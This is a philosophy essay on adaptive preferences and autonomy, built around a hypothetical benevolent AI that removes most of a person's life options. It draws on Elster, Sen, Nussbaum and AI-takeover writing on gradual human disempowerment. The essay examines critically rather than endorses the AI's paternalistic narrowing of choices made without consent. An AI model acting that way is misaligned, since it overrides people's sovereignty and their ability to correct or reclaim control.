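# Adaptive Preferences and Choice Among Options Selected by Someone Else

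## Choosing from options that someone else selected

Parents, employers, churches and governments all narrow the range of lives open to a person, and people tend to want what they can get. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has it because the alternatives are, or seem, out of reach. The standard example is the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach must be sour. Philosophers disagree about how much weight such preferences deserve, and about whether people can be autonomous, which roughly means running their own lives, while choosing from options that someone else has limited.

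An imaginary case involves both disagreements. Mara could lead any of 400 ways of life, which differ in work, place, company, faith and risk. An AI that aims at people's good, and judges it well, removes 388 of them and offers her the remaining 12. Nobody hurries or threatens her. She thinks it over, picks one gladly, and stays glad. The usual objections to those who claim to know best are that they serve themselves or get it wrong, but neither applies here because the case rules both out. What, if anything, has Mara lost?

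### Preferences and menus

A preference is for one thing over another. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, finds that much of the writing on adaptive preference neglects to ask what the preference is over. In Enoch's example, a teenager would most like to compose great music, with philosophy second and law last. She finds out that she lacks the talent to compose, and goes into philosophy. She already preferred philosophy to law, so that preference has not adapted. Something has adapted only if she now prefers philosophy to composing, and would do so even if she could compose. Similarly, Mara's pick can show which of the 12 lives she prefers to the other 11, but not how she ranks it against the 388.

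A person's option set, or menu, is all the alternatives she can actually take in a given choice, including refusing. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, treats the term as a later name for what John Stuart Mill called "a variety of situations". The menu-setter is whoever decides which alternatives go into another person's menu. The refusal outcome is what happens to a chooser who takes none of the alternatives on offer.

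What happens when someone refuses matters more than it might seem to. Enoch mentions that a victim who hands a wallet to a threatening robber, even enthusiastically, gives the robber no right to it. The robber has changed what happens if the victim refuses, but need not have changed anything the victim wants. If Mara refuses all 12 lives, she might carry on as before, or she might lose every kind of help the AI gives, and her cheerful choice looks rather different in the two cases.

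### Satisfied, free, and choosing for herself

Mara is satisfied by stipulation, but that doesn't settle whether she is free. A perfectly contented slave can do everything he wants to do, but few people would call him free. *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains how defenders of negative liberty (the absence of obstacles) respond to this case. If freedom meant being able to do what one wants, people could free themselves by wanting less, so these defenders count obstacles to whatever a person *might* want. By this measure, Mara has lost 388 freedoms, even though she might never have used them. Some theorists of positive liberty (control over one's own life) accept that a person can become freer by desiring less. Isaiah Berlin, who made the distinction between negative and positive liberty famous in 1958, compared this to getting rid of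 a wound by cutting off the leg.

Another question is whether the choice is her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) says, roughly, that freedom concerns whether a person can act on her desires, while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move her are independent and really hers. Accounts of autonomy commonly require competence (she can reason, control herself and avoid systematic self-deception) and authenticity (she would stand by her desires on reflection). Mara meets both conditions. Some philosophers also deny autonomy to anyone whose conditions of choice other people have severely limited, even if she entered them willingly. Critics reply that this would exclude a novice who freely takes a vow of obedience, so "autonomous" would just mean living in a way the theorist approves of. But that debate is about people who chose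 their restrictions, and Mara did not choose hers.

### Sovereignty and non-alienation

Enoch splits autonomy into two values. A person has autonomy as sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it. She has autonomy as non-alienation to the extent that the matter goes according to her deep commitments, whoever made the decision.

In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch gives the example of being served a fancy dessert while committed to a diet for the sake of his health and the people he loves. If he eats it, he keeps his sovereignty, because nobody forced him to eat it, but his life moves away from what he cares about most. If his son, who knows how weak-willed he is, takes the plate away, his life fits his commitments better, but he no longer has the final say about the dessert.

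Mara is in the same position as the father once the plate has gone. Her life fits her commitments because the AI knows her well enough to ensure that it does. But she did not have the final say over which lives she could choose from, and Enoch explicitly includes "what options are available to one" among the things over which a person can have or lack sovereignty. He also lists narrowing someone's options as a standard way to compromise autonomy, along with coercion, deception and, less certainly, manipulation. If an employer makes sure that a worker has nowhere else to go, the worker's decision to stay is much less autonomous, presumably even if the worker would have stayed anyway.

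Nobody has ever had the final say over all her options. Mara did not choose her century or her parents either. Enoch grants this, and says that the autonomous person is only a part-author of her life. So Mara's loss, if there is one, cannot simply be that she didn't draw up the list of 400. It has to come from the fact that somebody else had the final say over the list and exercised it.

Wall reaches a similar conclusion without supposing that someone else selects the options. He imagines a person with few or no options who leads exactly the life they want, and who gets it because they would choose it if they could. This person has no control over whether they get that life, so they cannot shape it, however well it fits what they value. Wall takes this as evidence that people can be satisfied with their lives without living on their own terms.

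According to Enoch, the philosopher Valdman argues that something very like sovereignty has no value. If Valdman is right, Mara has lost nothing that matters. Enoch responds by challenging anyone who agrees with Valdman to watch a scene from the television comedy *Curb Your Enthusiasm* and insist that the hostess's autonomy is in no sense compromised. This appeal to intuition will not persuade readers who lack the intuition. I suspect most readers will find the dessert example more convincing, because a father in that situation can be grateful for the result and still feel that his son has done something *to* him.

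Mara loses something further even if she counts as sovereign over her pick. Enoch compares autonomy to archery, where a skilled archer can hit the bullseye by a fluke, so that the skill does not explain the hit. Full autonomy likewise takes more than having the last word (sovereignty) and living by one's commitments (non-alienation). The person must live by them *because* she had the last word. Suppose a man who keeps kosher but has a weakness for bacon passes it over because the cafeteria's owner has deliberately placed it away from eye level. He has both sovereignty and non-alienation, but the first does not explain the second. Similarly, the AI's selection explains much of why Mara's life suits her so well, and the better the AI selects, the less her own choosing explains.

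Garnett, in *The Autonomous Life*, does without the two-part scheme. On his account a person is autonomous simply to the extent that others find it difficult to subject her to their wills. Mara scores badly on that measure, and presumably would have done so even if the AI had left all 400 lives in place, provided it could have removed them whenever it liked. (Philosophers call exposure to such a power, used or not, domination.)

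### What the case leaves open

The story of Mara leaves a good deal unsaid, and a verdict on it may well change as one fills in the details.

- Who or what removed the 388 lives? A drought can do it as thoroughly as an AI. Wall discusses a man who has fallen into a pit by sheer bad luck, and who cannot lead his life on his own terms although nobody put him there. He thinks the difference between interference and natural obstruction matters less than most writers suppose.
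- Why? The employer wants to keep a worker; the son wants his father to stay healthy. Some options also work against the person who has them, such as the song of the Sirens, which in the fable nobody can resist. If all 388 were like that, the AI has arguably protected Mara's autonomy.
- Does the AI tell her? She may believe that there were only ever 12. Wall imagines someone who deliberates over several options, takes the one he thinks best, and then learns that it was the only real one. He would have decided the same way regardless, and he still judges that his choice lacked something.
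- Can she get them back? If she need only ask, the AI has done little more than sort the list for her.
- Has the AI changed her wants as well as her menu? Enoch calls this distinction crucial. Someone who takes the best of a bad lot can still have preferences that are entirely her own, which is not so when her circumstances have shaped the preferences themselves.
- Did anyone agree to the arrangement, whether Mara, her parents or a majority of voters? Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers the players.

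### Tocqueville and Mill

The worry is much older than computing. In 1840 the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America*, tried to describe a kind of oppression he could not name. "Despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit, because the rulers he had in mind would be guardians. He imagined "an immense and tutelary power" standing above a crowd of people busy with small pleasures. It would provide for their security, foresee their needs, manage their main concerns and work willingly for their happiness, as long as it was the only judge of that happiness. It would resemble a parent's authority if it prepared them for adulthood, but it would try to keep them children. It would seldom force anyone to act, but it would narrow the range within which people use their will, until they had little use for it.

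Tocqueville did not think elections would solve this. He much preferred an elected guardian to an unaccountable one, but he expected that people who choose their master every few years and obey him in between would lose the habit of thinking for themselves, and therefore the ability to choose well. He feared control over small matters more than control over great ones because it comes up every day.

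In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill concedes that a person who lets the world choose his plan of life might be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way". He gives three reasons against following custom blindly: other people's experience may be too narrow or badly interpreted, it may be sound but not suit this particular person, and faculties grow only with use. The first two reasons don't apply to a benevolent AI that knows Mara well, but the third does. Mill compares judgement, discrimination and even moral preference to muscles, and someone who accepts a ready-made plan does not exercise them.

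Mara is not quite that person, since she did choose. Mill says that choosing a plan of life takes observation, reasoning to foresee, activity in gathering materials, discrimination in deciding, and firmness in holding to the decision. The AI did the observing and gathering and much of the foreseeing, while Mara did some of the discriminating and will need the firmness. Mill adds that people exercise these qualities in proportion to how much of their conduct they settle by their own judgement, so his complaint is one of degree. A careful menu-setter could partly meet it by offering 12 very different lives and leaving Mara a lot to work out, but this would not address Enoch's complaint about who has the last word.

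### Why writers on AI ask the question

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do a wide range of human tasks, that acts in humanity's best interests. Much of the writing on AI risk instead assumes that AI systems do not care about human flourishing, which Bales takes as a working assumption. Krook compares his scenario to a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot look after their own interests. People could assert themselves, but they would do better if they submitted. Krook expects them to submit and then lose the skill of deciding, much as Tocqueville expected of the voters he described.

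Whether such people would still be in charge of their lives depends partly on what "in charge" means. Bales distinguishes domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build good daily lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. Mara is not incapacitated, but a world full of people like her could still be disenfranchised. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes that outcome, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful say. It distinguishes this from ordinary delegation by whether people keep realistic means to revise objectives and take back authority, so it matters a great deal whether Mara can recover the 388.

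*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) distinguishes selecting an option from opting, which means making a consequential choice that transforms one's life. Even when many options are available, an AI system can present one future as the responsible or realistic one, on terms too opaque to examine, so that this future seems to express the person's own agency.

Krook claims more than his argument needs. He holds that captives cannot be truly happy, but the contented slave is a better example if his contentment is real. He also assumes that no reward could make up for lost autonomy. Enoch claims only that an autonomous life is better than an otherwise equal life without autonomy, and that autonomy comes in degrees. If that is right, the AI may have made Mara's life worse in one way and still left her better off overall, depending on how bad the 388 lives were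 and how firmly it has shut them off.

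## Elster on wanting less because less is available

Mara is content with one of the 12 lives that the AI left her, but Elster's 1982 essay *Sour grapes* gives a reason to doubt that her contentment shows the AI did her no harm. Elster criticizes utilitarianism, which judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. He asks why want satisfaction should guide the choice between arrangements if the limits on what people can get have already shaped what they want. A utilitarian would see no loss in excluding the fox from the grapes, because the fox thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he can't have them, so his low opinion of the grapes is a bad reason for keeping him away from them.

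A slightly different version of the essay became a chapter of *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983), in which Elster also discusses irrational beliefs and the limits of self-control. Richard Holton, who wrote the preface to the book's 2016 edition, argues that if people's wants adapted without limit, any arrangement would satisfy them, and a utilitarian would have no way to choose between arrangements.

### Adaptation and its neighbours

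A person's wants can match their options for many reasons, and Elster uses "adaptive preference" for only one of them. Wanting many things one can't have is hard to live with, and something like a drive relieves the tension by changing the wants. The person doesn't decide on this change and usually doesn't notice it. Elster distinguishes it from five things that look similar.

Elster distinguishes learning about a situation from becoming resigned to it. He borrows a case from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a farm labourer would rather stay in the countryside than earn more in a city, but might come to prefer the city after moving. If he prefers it because he has found out what city life is really like, sending him back to the farm would not by itself undo the new preference. If he has merely resigned himself to the city, sending him back would restore the old one. Elster treats this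 difference as a rough guide, since addiction can be irreversible too, and a person can also change back by learning still more.

The difference matters for utilitarians. They can account for learning by giving more weight to people who have tried both lives, and a government could even arrange trial periods. Elster's reservation is that people who spent every second year of childhood in the countryside would choose with better information but have less character. Utilitarians can't account for resignation in the same way. If people come to prefer wherever they are, a planner who relies on their rankings has no more reason to move them than to leave them alone.

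In precommitment, people restrict their own options on purpose. Some couples, for example, marry because they want a barrier against leaving each other on a whim. In adaptation, by contrast, the restriction comes first and produces the want. But precommitment can turn into adaptation, because a couple who married to protect their love may later love each other only because leaving is hard. Elster remarks that other people avoid marriage for this reason. *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (Mongin 1991) adds the case of a soldier who asks to go to the front. He may only want to be where the fighting is, or he may hope that having no way out will make him brave, in which case he is deliberately using adaptation on himself. Mara did neither, since she never asked the AI to remove anything.

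In manipulation, someone else changes a person's wants. The political theorist Steven Lukes called getting people to want what you want them to want the supreme exercise of power. Elster agrees that rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but he denies that this benefit explains the contentment. He thinks the subjects adapt because they themselves find frustration unbearable. He also doubts that rulers could implant wants by trying to. On this account, an AI that removes 388 possible lives from Mara's options and leaves her to get used to it has not manipulated her, but it has if it also deliberately makes her dislike the sea.

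In character planning, a person who sees that she is frustrated, and understands why, deliberately sets out to change her own wants, as Stoics, Buddhists and followers of Spinoza have recommended. She acts on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. Elster thinks the results often differ from those of adaptation. Adaptation tends to overshoot, so that people want even less than they could get, and it usually works by lowering their opinion of what is out of reach, whereas planning aims to raise their opinion of what is within reach. A man in a less than perfect marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he can cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. Both relieve his frustration, but the second also raises his opinion of his wife. A planner can also leave a few wants slightly out of reach, which Elster, following Leibniz, believes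 happiness requires.

In the preface to the 1983 book, Elster says that his earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens*, was too enthusiastic about people choosing their own characters, and he calls it hubris to think that one can be master of one's soul. Holton mentions in his preface insomniacs, whose efforts to sleep keep them awake.

Wishful thinking changes a person's view of the facts, while adaptation changes how much she values her options. A man whose employer passes him over for promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking. He may decide that the top job isn't worth having anyway, which is adaptation. Or he may rearrange his life to enjoy the leisure that a lesser job allows, which is character planning. The fox is an awkward example for Elster's theory, because in La Fontaine's French version he says that the grapes are too green, and he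 is mistaken about that. Holton points out that if the fox had simply stopped wanting the grapes, he would have made no mistake.

### Forbidden fruit

Sometimes people come to prefer options that are not available to them. Elster calls this counteradaptive preference, and his example is a person who prefers London when he lives in Paris and Paris when he lives in London. Nobody would choose to be like this, so Elster attributes it to a perverse drive.

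It can be ruinous as well as tiresome. Elster takes an illustration from the economist von Weizsäcker, in which a person holds amounts of two goods and always wants more of whichever is scarcer. He starts with ½ of the first and 1½ of the second. He gladly swaps this for ¾ and ½, then for ¼ and ¾, then for ⅜ and ¼. Every swap adds half as much again to the scarce good and cuts the plentiful one to a third, so it looks like an improvement at the time, and he ends up with almost nothing. A very conservative person makes the opposite mistake. Offered the same swaps in reverse, she refuses each one because it would reduce what she has most of, and so she stays poor. Elster considers her a close relative of the adapted person. (Von Weizsäcker himself later took a friendlier view of adaptive preferences, and argues that they allow economists to extend the standard theory of welfare.)

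Elster finds counteradaptive preferences less troubling for ethics than adaptive ones. Someone who gets rid of the craving for novelty becomes both more autonomous and more satisfied, whereas someone who stops adapting may become more autonomous but less happy.

Mongin spotted a flaw in the London and Paris example. The traveller can always go to the other city, so his location changes but his options don't. The proverb about the grass on the other side of the fence would have been a better counterpart to the fox. The distinction matters because Mara might love her life either because the other 388 lives are gone or because it is the one she is living. In the second case, she would have grown just as fond of it with all 400 still open, so only the first would be an effect of what the AI did.

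### Can Elster separate adaptation from planning?

Elster disapproves of adaptation and mostly approves of character planning, although in both a person's wants change to fit her limits. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three possible ways to distinguish the two in Elster's writing and concludes that none works.

One proposed reason why adaptation compromises autonomy and character planning does not is that adaptation is "purely causal", while people plan their characters by conscious strategies, but planning has causes too. Another is that adaptation happens unconsciously. But most wants form unconsciously, including wants for food and sleep, and it would be very strict to say that hunger compromises anyone's autonomy. The last is that drives produce adaptation while second-order desires produce planning. Colburn challenges this with a case from the philosopher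 Marilyn Friedman. A wife whose upbringing has taught her to value obedience wants not to have disobedient wants, so she unconsciously suppresses her reluctance to wash the dishes. Her second-order desire caused the suppression, but she hardly seems autonomous.

Colburn then proposes a repair based on whether the influence is hidden from the person. Bovens (1992) looks at the result instead, arguing in *Sour grapes and character planning* that planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. As Colburn explains it, the planner revises her reasons for ranking things as she does, while the fox changes his mind about these particular grapes without rethinking what makes grapes worth eating.

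### The reversal test

Usually nobody can observe how a want came about, so Elster tentatively proposes a test that uses only rankings. Suppose a person ranks every option in the global set, including those she can't currently have, under each of two option sets, S1 and S2. Her preferences meet the condition for autonomy only if there is no pair x and y for which she strictly prefers x to y under S1 and y to x under S2. A change of options may turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but it may not reverse a strict preference.

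Elster allows a preference to become indifference, or indifference to become a preference, because deliberate planning could explain either change. Someone may learn to value an available option as much as one she has lost. She may also stop making fine distinctions between things she can no longer have and start making them between things she can now have. But the fox has no reason to reverse his preference for raspberries over strawberries when he gives up on the grapes.

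Elster gives a conjectural example. A free man would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is in the camp and can only be a prisoner or a guard, he would rather be a guard than a civilian, and a civilian than a prisoner.

| Pair | Ranking when free | Ranking in the camp | Strict reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and prisoner | Civilian higher | Civilian higher | No |
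| Civilian and guard | Civilian higher | Guard higher | Yes |
| Prisoner and guard | Prisoner higher | Guard higher | Yes |

The man fails Elster's test because two of his preferences reversed, and one reversal would have been enough. His favourite of all the options is available to him both before and after, but Elster does not count that alone as proof of adaptation. If the man had become indifferent between being a civilian and being a prisoner, and still ranked both above being a guard, he would have passed, and Elster would have credited him with truly Stoic self-mastery.

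Suppose that Mara, with all 400 lives open, would have ranked crewing a sailing ship above teaching in a village school, and teaching above keeping an orchard. The AI leaves the school and the orchard on her menu and removes the ship. If she now ranks teaching above sailing, she fails the test. If she ranks them equally, she passes. She also fails if she ranks the orchard above the school, which is odder because both were open to her all along and losing the ship has no bearing on how they compare. If teaching was her favourite from the start, she passes because her wants haven't changed.

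Her cheerful choice of the school is compatible with all of these except the one in which she prefers the orchard. Applying the test requires knowing how she ranked the removed lives before the AI removed them and how she ranks them now. If the AI made its selection when Mara was a small child, there may be no earlier ranking to compare. Mongin similarly doubts that people can easily rank ways of life that don't yet exist, although shoppers can judge goods they can't afford.

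### What the test misses

Learning also reverses rankings. If Mara teaches for a year and loves it far more than she expected, she may rank it above sailing for very good reasons, yet she still fails Elster's test. This is awkward for Elster, who thinks ethics requires attention to preferences learned from experience. His earlier mark of learning helps a little. If the 388 lives became available to her again and she still ranked teaching first, she probably learned something. If she immediately ranked sailing first again, she had probably adapted. But this check requires lifting the restriction to find out what it did to her.

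The test also lets through some people who have adapted. Elster permits a shift to indifference because a Stoic might reach it on purpose, but a drive can also produce it. If Mara once longed for the sea and then, without noticing, stopped caring either way, she has clearly adapted, yet she passes the test. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, defines adaptive preference as requiring a strict reversal, so Mara wouldn't count as adapted under that definition either.

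A preference reversal is harder to detect when the menu shrinks in small steps. Suppose the AI cuts the menu from 400 options to 100, and later to 12. Mara prefers sailing to teaching at first, is indifferent after the first cut, and prefers teaching after the second. Anyone who compares each ranking only with the one before it will find no reversal, so detecting it requires a record of what she wanted at the beginning.

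### Freedom and small menus

Berlin objected to the idea that people become freer by wanting less, but Elster thinks this objection fails to distinguish two cases. Berlin talks about *conditioning* people out of their desires, which is manipulation. A person who deliberately shapes her own wants to fit her circumstances has a better claim to be free. So Elster proposes that being free means being free to do everything one *autonomously* wants to do.

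That definition requires a way to tell which wants are autonomous. Elster admits that he doesn't have one, so he falls back on counting. Other things being equal, a person is freer the more things she wants to do and could either do or leave undone, and the more important those things are. The requirement that she could leave them undone screens out adaptation, because if she knows she could avoid doing something, necessity can't be what makes her want it. Elster thinks that a person is freer to worship, for instance, if she is also free not to.

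This seems too quick. Costella describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government bans medical education, and then comes to prefer farming. Suppose Bob could also become a baker. He wants to farm, and he is free to farm or not, so farming counts in full towards his freedom. But his preference for farming over medicine still came from the ban. His freedom not to farm shows only that being stuck with farming isn't why he likes it. Mara can likewise turn down any of the 12 lives by taking another, but that doesn't show why she prefers hers to the 388 that were left out.

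Costella is interested in how economists measure freedom. One approach is to count how many of a person's favourite options each set contains. Before Bob adapts, only the set that includes medicine contains his favourite, so the ban has made him less free. After he adapts, his favourite is farming, which both sets contain, so the ban seems not to have reduced his freedom. Costella proposes also counting options that a person rejects, provided that rejecting them expresses something about her. Medicine can then still count after Bob stops wanting it.

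Elster also argues, more generally, that an option set is less likely to have shaped a person's wants the larger it is and the more her wants go beyond it. A small set is therefore grounds for suspicion, and so is a large one whose best option happens to be her favourite thing of all. Unsatisfied longings are some evidence that her wants aren't adaptive, because someone who wants many things she can't have evidently doesn't limit her wants to what is available.

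Mara attracts suspicion on both counts. Her menu has shrunk from 400 options to 12, and if she had adapted, we would expect her to think that her life is the best of all 400. When a drought or a dictator removes most of a person's options, such satisfaction looks suspicious because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best one survived. But a benevolent AI that knew Mara well would have kept her favourite on the menu, so she might think her life is the best even if she hadn't adapted. The better the AI is at its job, the less an observer can learn from her contentment about whether she has adapted.

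### The Industrial Revolution

Elster argues that contentment can mislead, and also that more contentment is sometimes worse. His example is Britain between 1750 and 1850. Historians who ask whether industrialisation made people better off look at wages, employment, sickness and death. Elster also considers wants. Suppose that industry raised people's wants faster than their means of satisfying them.

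Elster compares three states of society. State x is pre-industrial, y is the industrial state that people got, and z is one in which industry brings more people more benefits. Before industrialisation, people prefer x to both of the others. Afterwards, they prefer z to y and y to x. Elster also assumes that people living in x with their old wants are more satisfied in total than people living in y with their new ones. These assumptions are consistent, as an invented example shows. Pre-industrial people might score x at 100, y at 80 and z at 70, while industrial people might score x at 40, y at 90 and z at 120. Industrial people would hate to go back, since their satisfaction would fall from 90 to 40, yet they are less satisfied than pre-industrial people were at 100.

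Utilitarians who use only the order in which people rank things can't choose between x and y, because x is better by the old ranking and y by the new one. Those who add up amounts of satisfaction must prefer x, because 100 is more than 90. Elster finds this unacceptable because he doesn't believe that the smallest loss of satisfaction always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. If it did, handing out tranquillisers would be an acceptable way to solve social problems. He sides with Friedrich Engels, who thought that pre-industrial life, however cosy, was "not worthy of human beings".

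A utilitarian could accept that a little frustration makes people happier, and plan for the amount that makes them happiest. Elster claims that even more frustration than that may be worth having if autonomy requires it, though he doesn't value frustration for its own sake. He also grants that the pursuit of material goods can become an addiction, but he thinks early industrial workers were far from that point.

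Elster acknowledges a gap in his argument. People may be frustrated because they want more or because they expect too much. Research on American soldiers in the Second World War found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. The sociologist Robert Merton explained this by saying that good prospects had produced excessive hopes. A utilitarian could dismiss frustration that rests on irrational beliefs, and might then say that industrial workers with realistic expectations would have been happier than their grandparents. Elster replies that even a modest chance of getting ahead can make people acutely dissatisfied, but he isn't sure of this and leaves readers to decide how much the gap matters.

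Mongin found a different problem. Elster's main example of people *gaining* autonomy fails his own test of autonomy, because people who prefer x to y before industrialisation and y to x after it have reversed a strict preference. Elster does say that he detects the release from adaptation by another sign, which is that people now most want something they don't have. But then his two signs of autonomy conflict in this case.

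Part of the trouble is that a strict reversal can show that the change of options moved a person's wants, but not which ranking was the adapted one. In the camp the later ranking looks corrupt, whereas in the Industrial Revolution, if Elster is right, the earlier one does. Suppose that Mara gets her 388 lives back and is soon miserable because she can't decide between the ship and four others. She might fail the test, but it would be strange to conclude that her wants were autonomous until then. Elster would probably say that autonomy may be worth her misery. He doesn't say how much misery it would be worth, since he claims only that autonomy must win in some cases.

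### Autonomy as what is left over

All of this depends on autonomy, which Elster never defines. He says that *Sour Grapes* will mostly proceed as if autonomy is to desires what judgement is to beliefs. The comparison doesn't take him very far, because a rational belief rests on good judgement of the evidence, and there is no obvious evidence for a desire to rest on. In the book he settles for treating autonomy as "a mere residual", what remains after removing the desires that came from a list of bad mechanisms. In the essay he admits that he can't confidently call a desire autonomous just because it came from none of them.

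Colburn objects that this is circular. To know which mechanisms belong on the list, one must already know what makes a mechanism bad, and Elster's answer is that it undermines autonomy. The objection is good but less damaging than it might seem, because people can often recognise a bad way of coming to want something before they have a theory of why it is bad, as most readers do with the prisoner who comes to admire the guards. But Elster lacks a way to decide new cases. Mara's case is new because his list doesn't include a benevolent expert removing options for her sake.

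Elster concludes that ethics has to consider how people came to have their preferences. Two people can have identical preferences and be equally satisfied even if only one of them adapted, so an observer who knows only their present wants can't tell them apart. He considers the shortcut of looking at people's past preferences without asking what caused them, and watching for people whose wants shift whenever their options do. He thinks this would work only crudely, since someone who adapted once may not adapt again. It would work particularly badly in Mara's case, because the AI cut her menu only once.

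## Sen and Nussbaum on contentment as a poor measure of how people fare

Elster's fox wanted the grapes before he decided they were sour, but many people who have always lived with little never wanted much more, so they have no earlier desires to compare with their present ones. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum mostly write about people like these. They share Elster's distrust of contentment, but their remedy is to judge how a person fares by what she can actually do, regardless of why she is content.

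### Small mercies

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen grants that the man's happiness is worth having but denies that it gives him a high standard of living, which has to depend on the life he leads. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, quotes other examples of Sen's: the hopeless beggar, the dominated housewife and the hardened unemployed, who take pleasure in small mercies because they have to keep going.

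People who expect years of deprivation limit their wants to what seems possible. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a chapter by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, quotes Sen's remark that feasibility affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". Such people will therefore complain little when asked how satisfied they are.

Sen's evidence includes a survey from 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, in an area near Calcutta. In it, 45.6% of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of widows. None of the widows chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two words. Indian widows tend to be badly off for food and health care, so one would expect them to complain more than widowers. This evidence is weaker than a medical examination of the same women would be, because it relies on how widows usually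 fare.

Elster's reversal test could miss this kind of adaptation. Sen points out that economists use satisfaction either as the thing that makes a life go well or merely as a way to rank the goods a person might have, and that the two uses can give opposite answers. His example is someone who becomes harder to please, but the reverse fits deprivation better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman gets 50 units of satisfaction from a decent diet and would get 30 from a poor one. Hardship then leaves her with only the poor diet and makes her easier to please, so she gets 60 from it and would get 80 from the decent one. She still ranks the decent diet higher, so she passes Elster's test, yet her satisfaction has risen from 50 to 60 while her diet has got worse.

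### What people can do and be

Sen proposes to measure capability, meaning what a person is really able to do and be. Whether a widow can get enough to eat or see a doctor doesn't depend on how cheerful she is. Income is also a poor measure, because people need different amounts to be able to do the same things. Nussbaum explains in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that a pregnant woman needs more food than other women, and that teaching girls to read costs more than teaching boys where custom discourages girls from going to school. Sen measures what people could do, not just what they do, because a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the one fasting could eat.

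Adaptation can still affect assessments based on capabilities. If a community decides which capabilities matter, people with low hopes may leave out the ones they have given up on. A person may also have an opportunity but not take it because she thinks it isn't for people like her. The LibreTexts chapter cites Tania Burchardt's work on a cohort of British people born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who stayed. Someone who counted only opportunities would attribute the difference to taste. Robeyns also cites David Clark, who finds only limited support in development studies for the claim that adaptation is widespread.

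Sen won't say which capabilities matter most, because he thinks people should settle that by democratic deliberation. Nussbaum objects that nobody can promote freedom in general, since some freedoms limit others. Rich people's freedom to make large political donations reduces the influence of other people's votes, and laws against sexual harassment limit men's freedom. So she thinks anyone proposing a theory of justice has to say which freedoms are central, and she supplies a list.

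### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women near Mahabubnagar

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, admits that her list of capabilities includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves, and that some still don't pursue. Her defence of the list, which also appears in *Women and Human Development*, begins with women she met in India.

Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She eventually left, and now helps other women report abuse to the police. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and could not be promoted. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did the housework. She saw nothing wrong with any of this. Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area near Mahabubnagar,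 in Andhra Pradesh. Their village had no reliable clean water. They did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy until a government programme reached them. They then began to press the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

Nussbaum uses these cases against two extreme views. Subjective welfarism holds that all existing preferences count equally in politics, so it gives no reason to raise Jayamma's wages while she accepts them. What Nussbaum calls platonism holds that people's wants have no bearing on what is good for them. On that view, it doesn't matter that the women near Mahabubnagar are glad of the changes and would not go back.

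### Why correcting preferences is not enough

Few economists are pure welfarists, since most would correct people's preferences before counting them. Nussbaum asks how far such corrections can go without relying on a view about what is good.

The mildest correction is to supply missing facts. The economist Christopher Bliss accepts that poor people may not realise how unhealthy they are and that an expert may. This would help the women near Mahabubnagar, but it would do much less for Jayamma, who knew what the kiln paid her.

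John Harsanyi goes further, defining a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Nussbaum asks what that state of mind is. Vasanti presumably isn't in it, because she fears her husband, and neither is Jayamma, because she has always believed that women should expect less. But anyone who requires freedom from fear and a sense of one's own worth has already taken a position on how women ought to live. Harsanyi also excludes preferences based on sadism, envy or malice, because he thinks utilitarianism rests on goodwill between members of a moral community. Nussbaum thinks his account depends mostly on this ideal, which he didn't derive from anyone's preferences.

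Richard Brandt tries to identify rational desires without appealing to values. In what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, a person reflects repeatedly and vividly on the facts, with no pressure from authority, no evaluative language, and no reward or punishment. The desires that survive are rational. Brandt expects this process to remove an aversion to collecting rubbish, or to marrying someone of another race, because a child would not feel it without cultural teaching. Nussbaum replies that the same child might not object to cruelty or care about free speech either, so a method that removed everything culture teaches would remove too much.

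Nussbaum's simplest example is the videos made by SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in India. They show poor women doing things their viewers had thought impossible, which gives the viewers the confidence to try. Nussbaum counts this as an improvement in what the viewers want, but she would not if the videos taught them to stay indoors or put up with beatings. She doubts that any purely formal test would tell the two cases apart.

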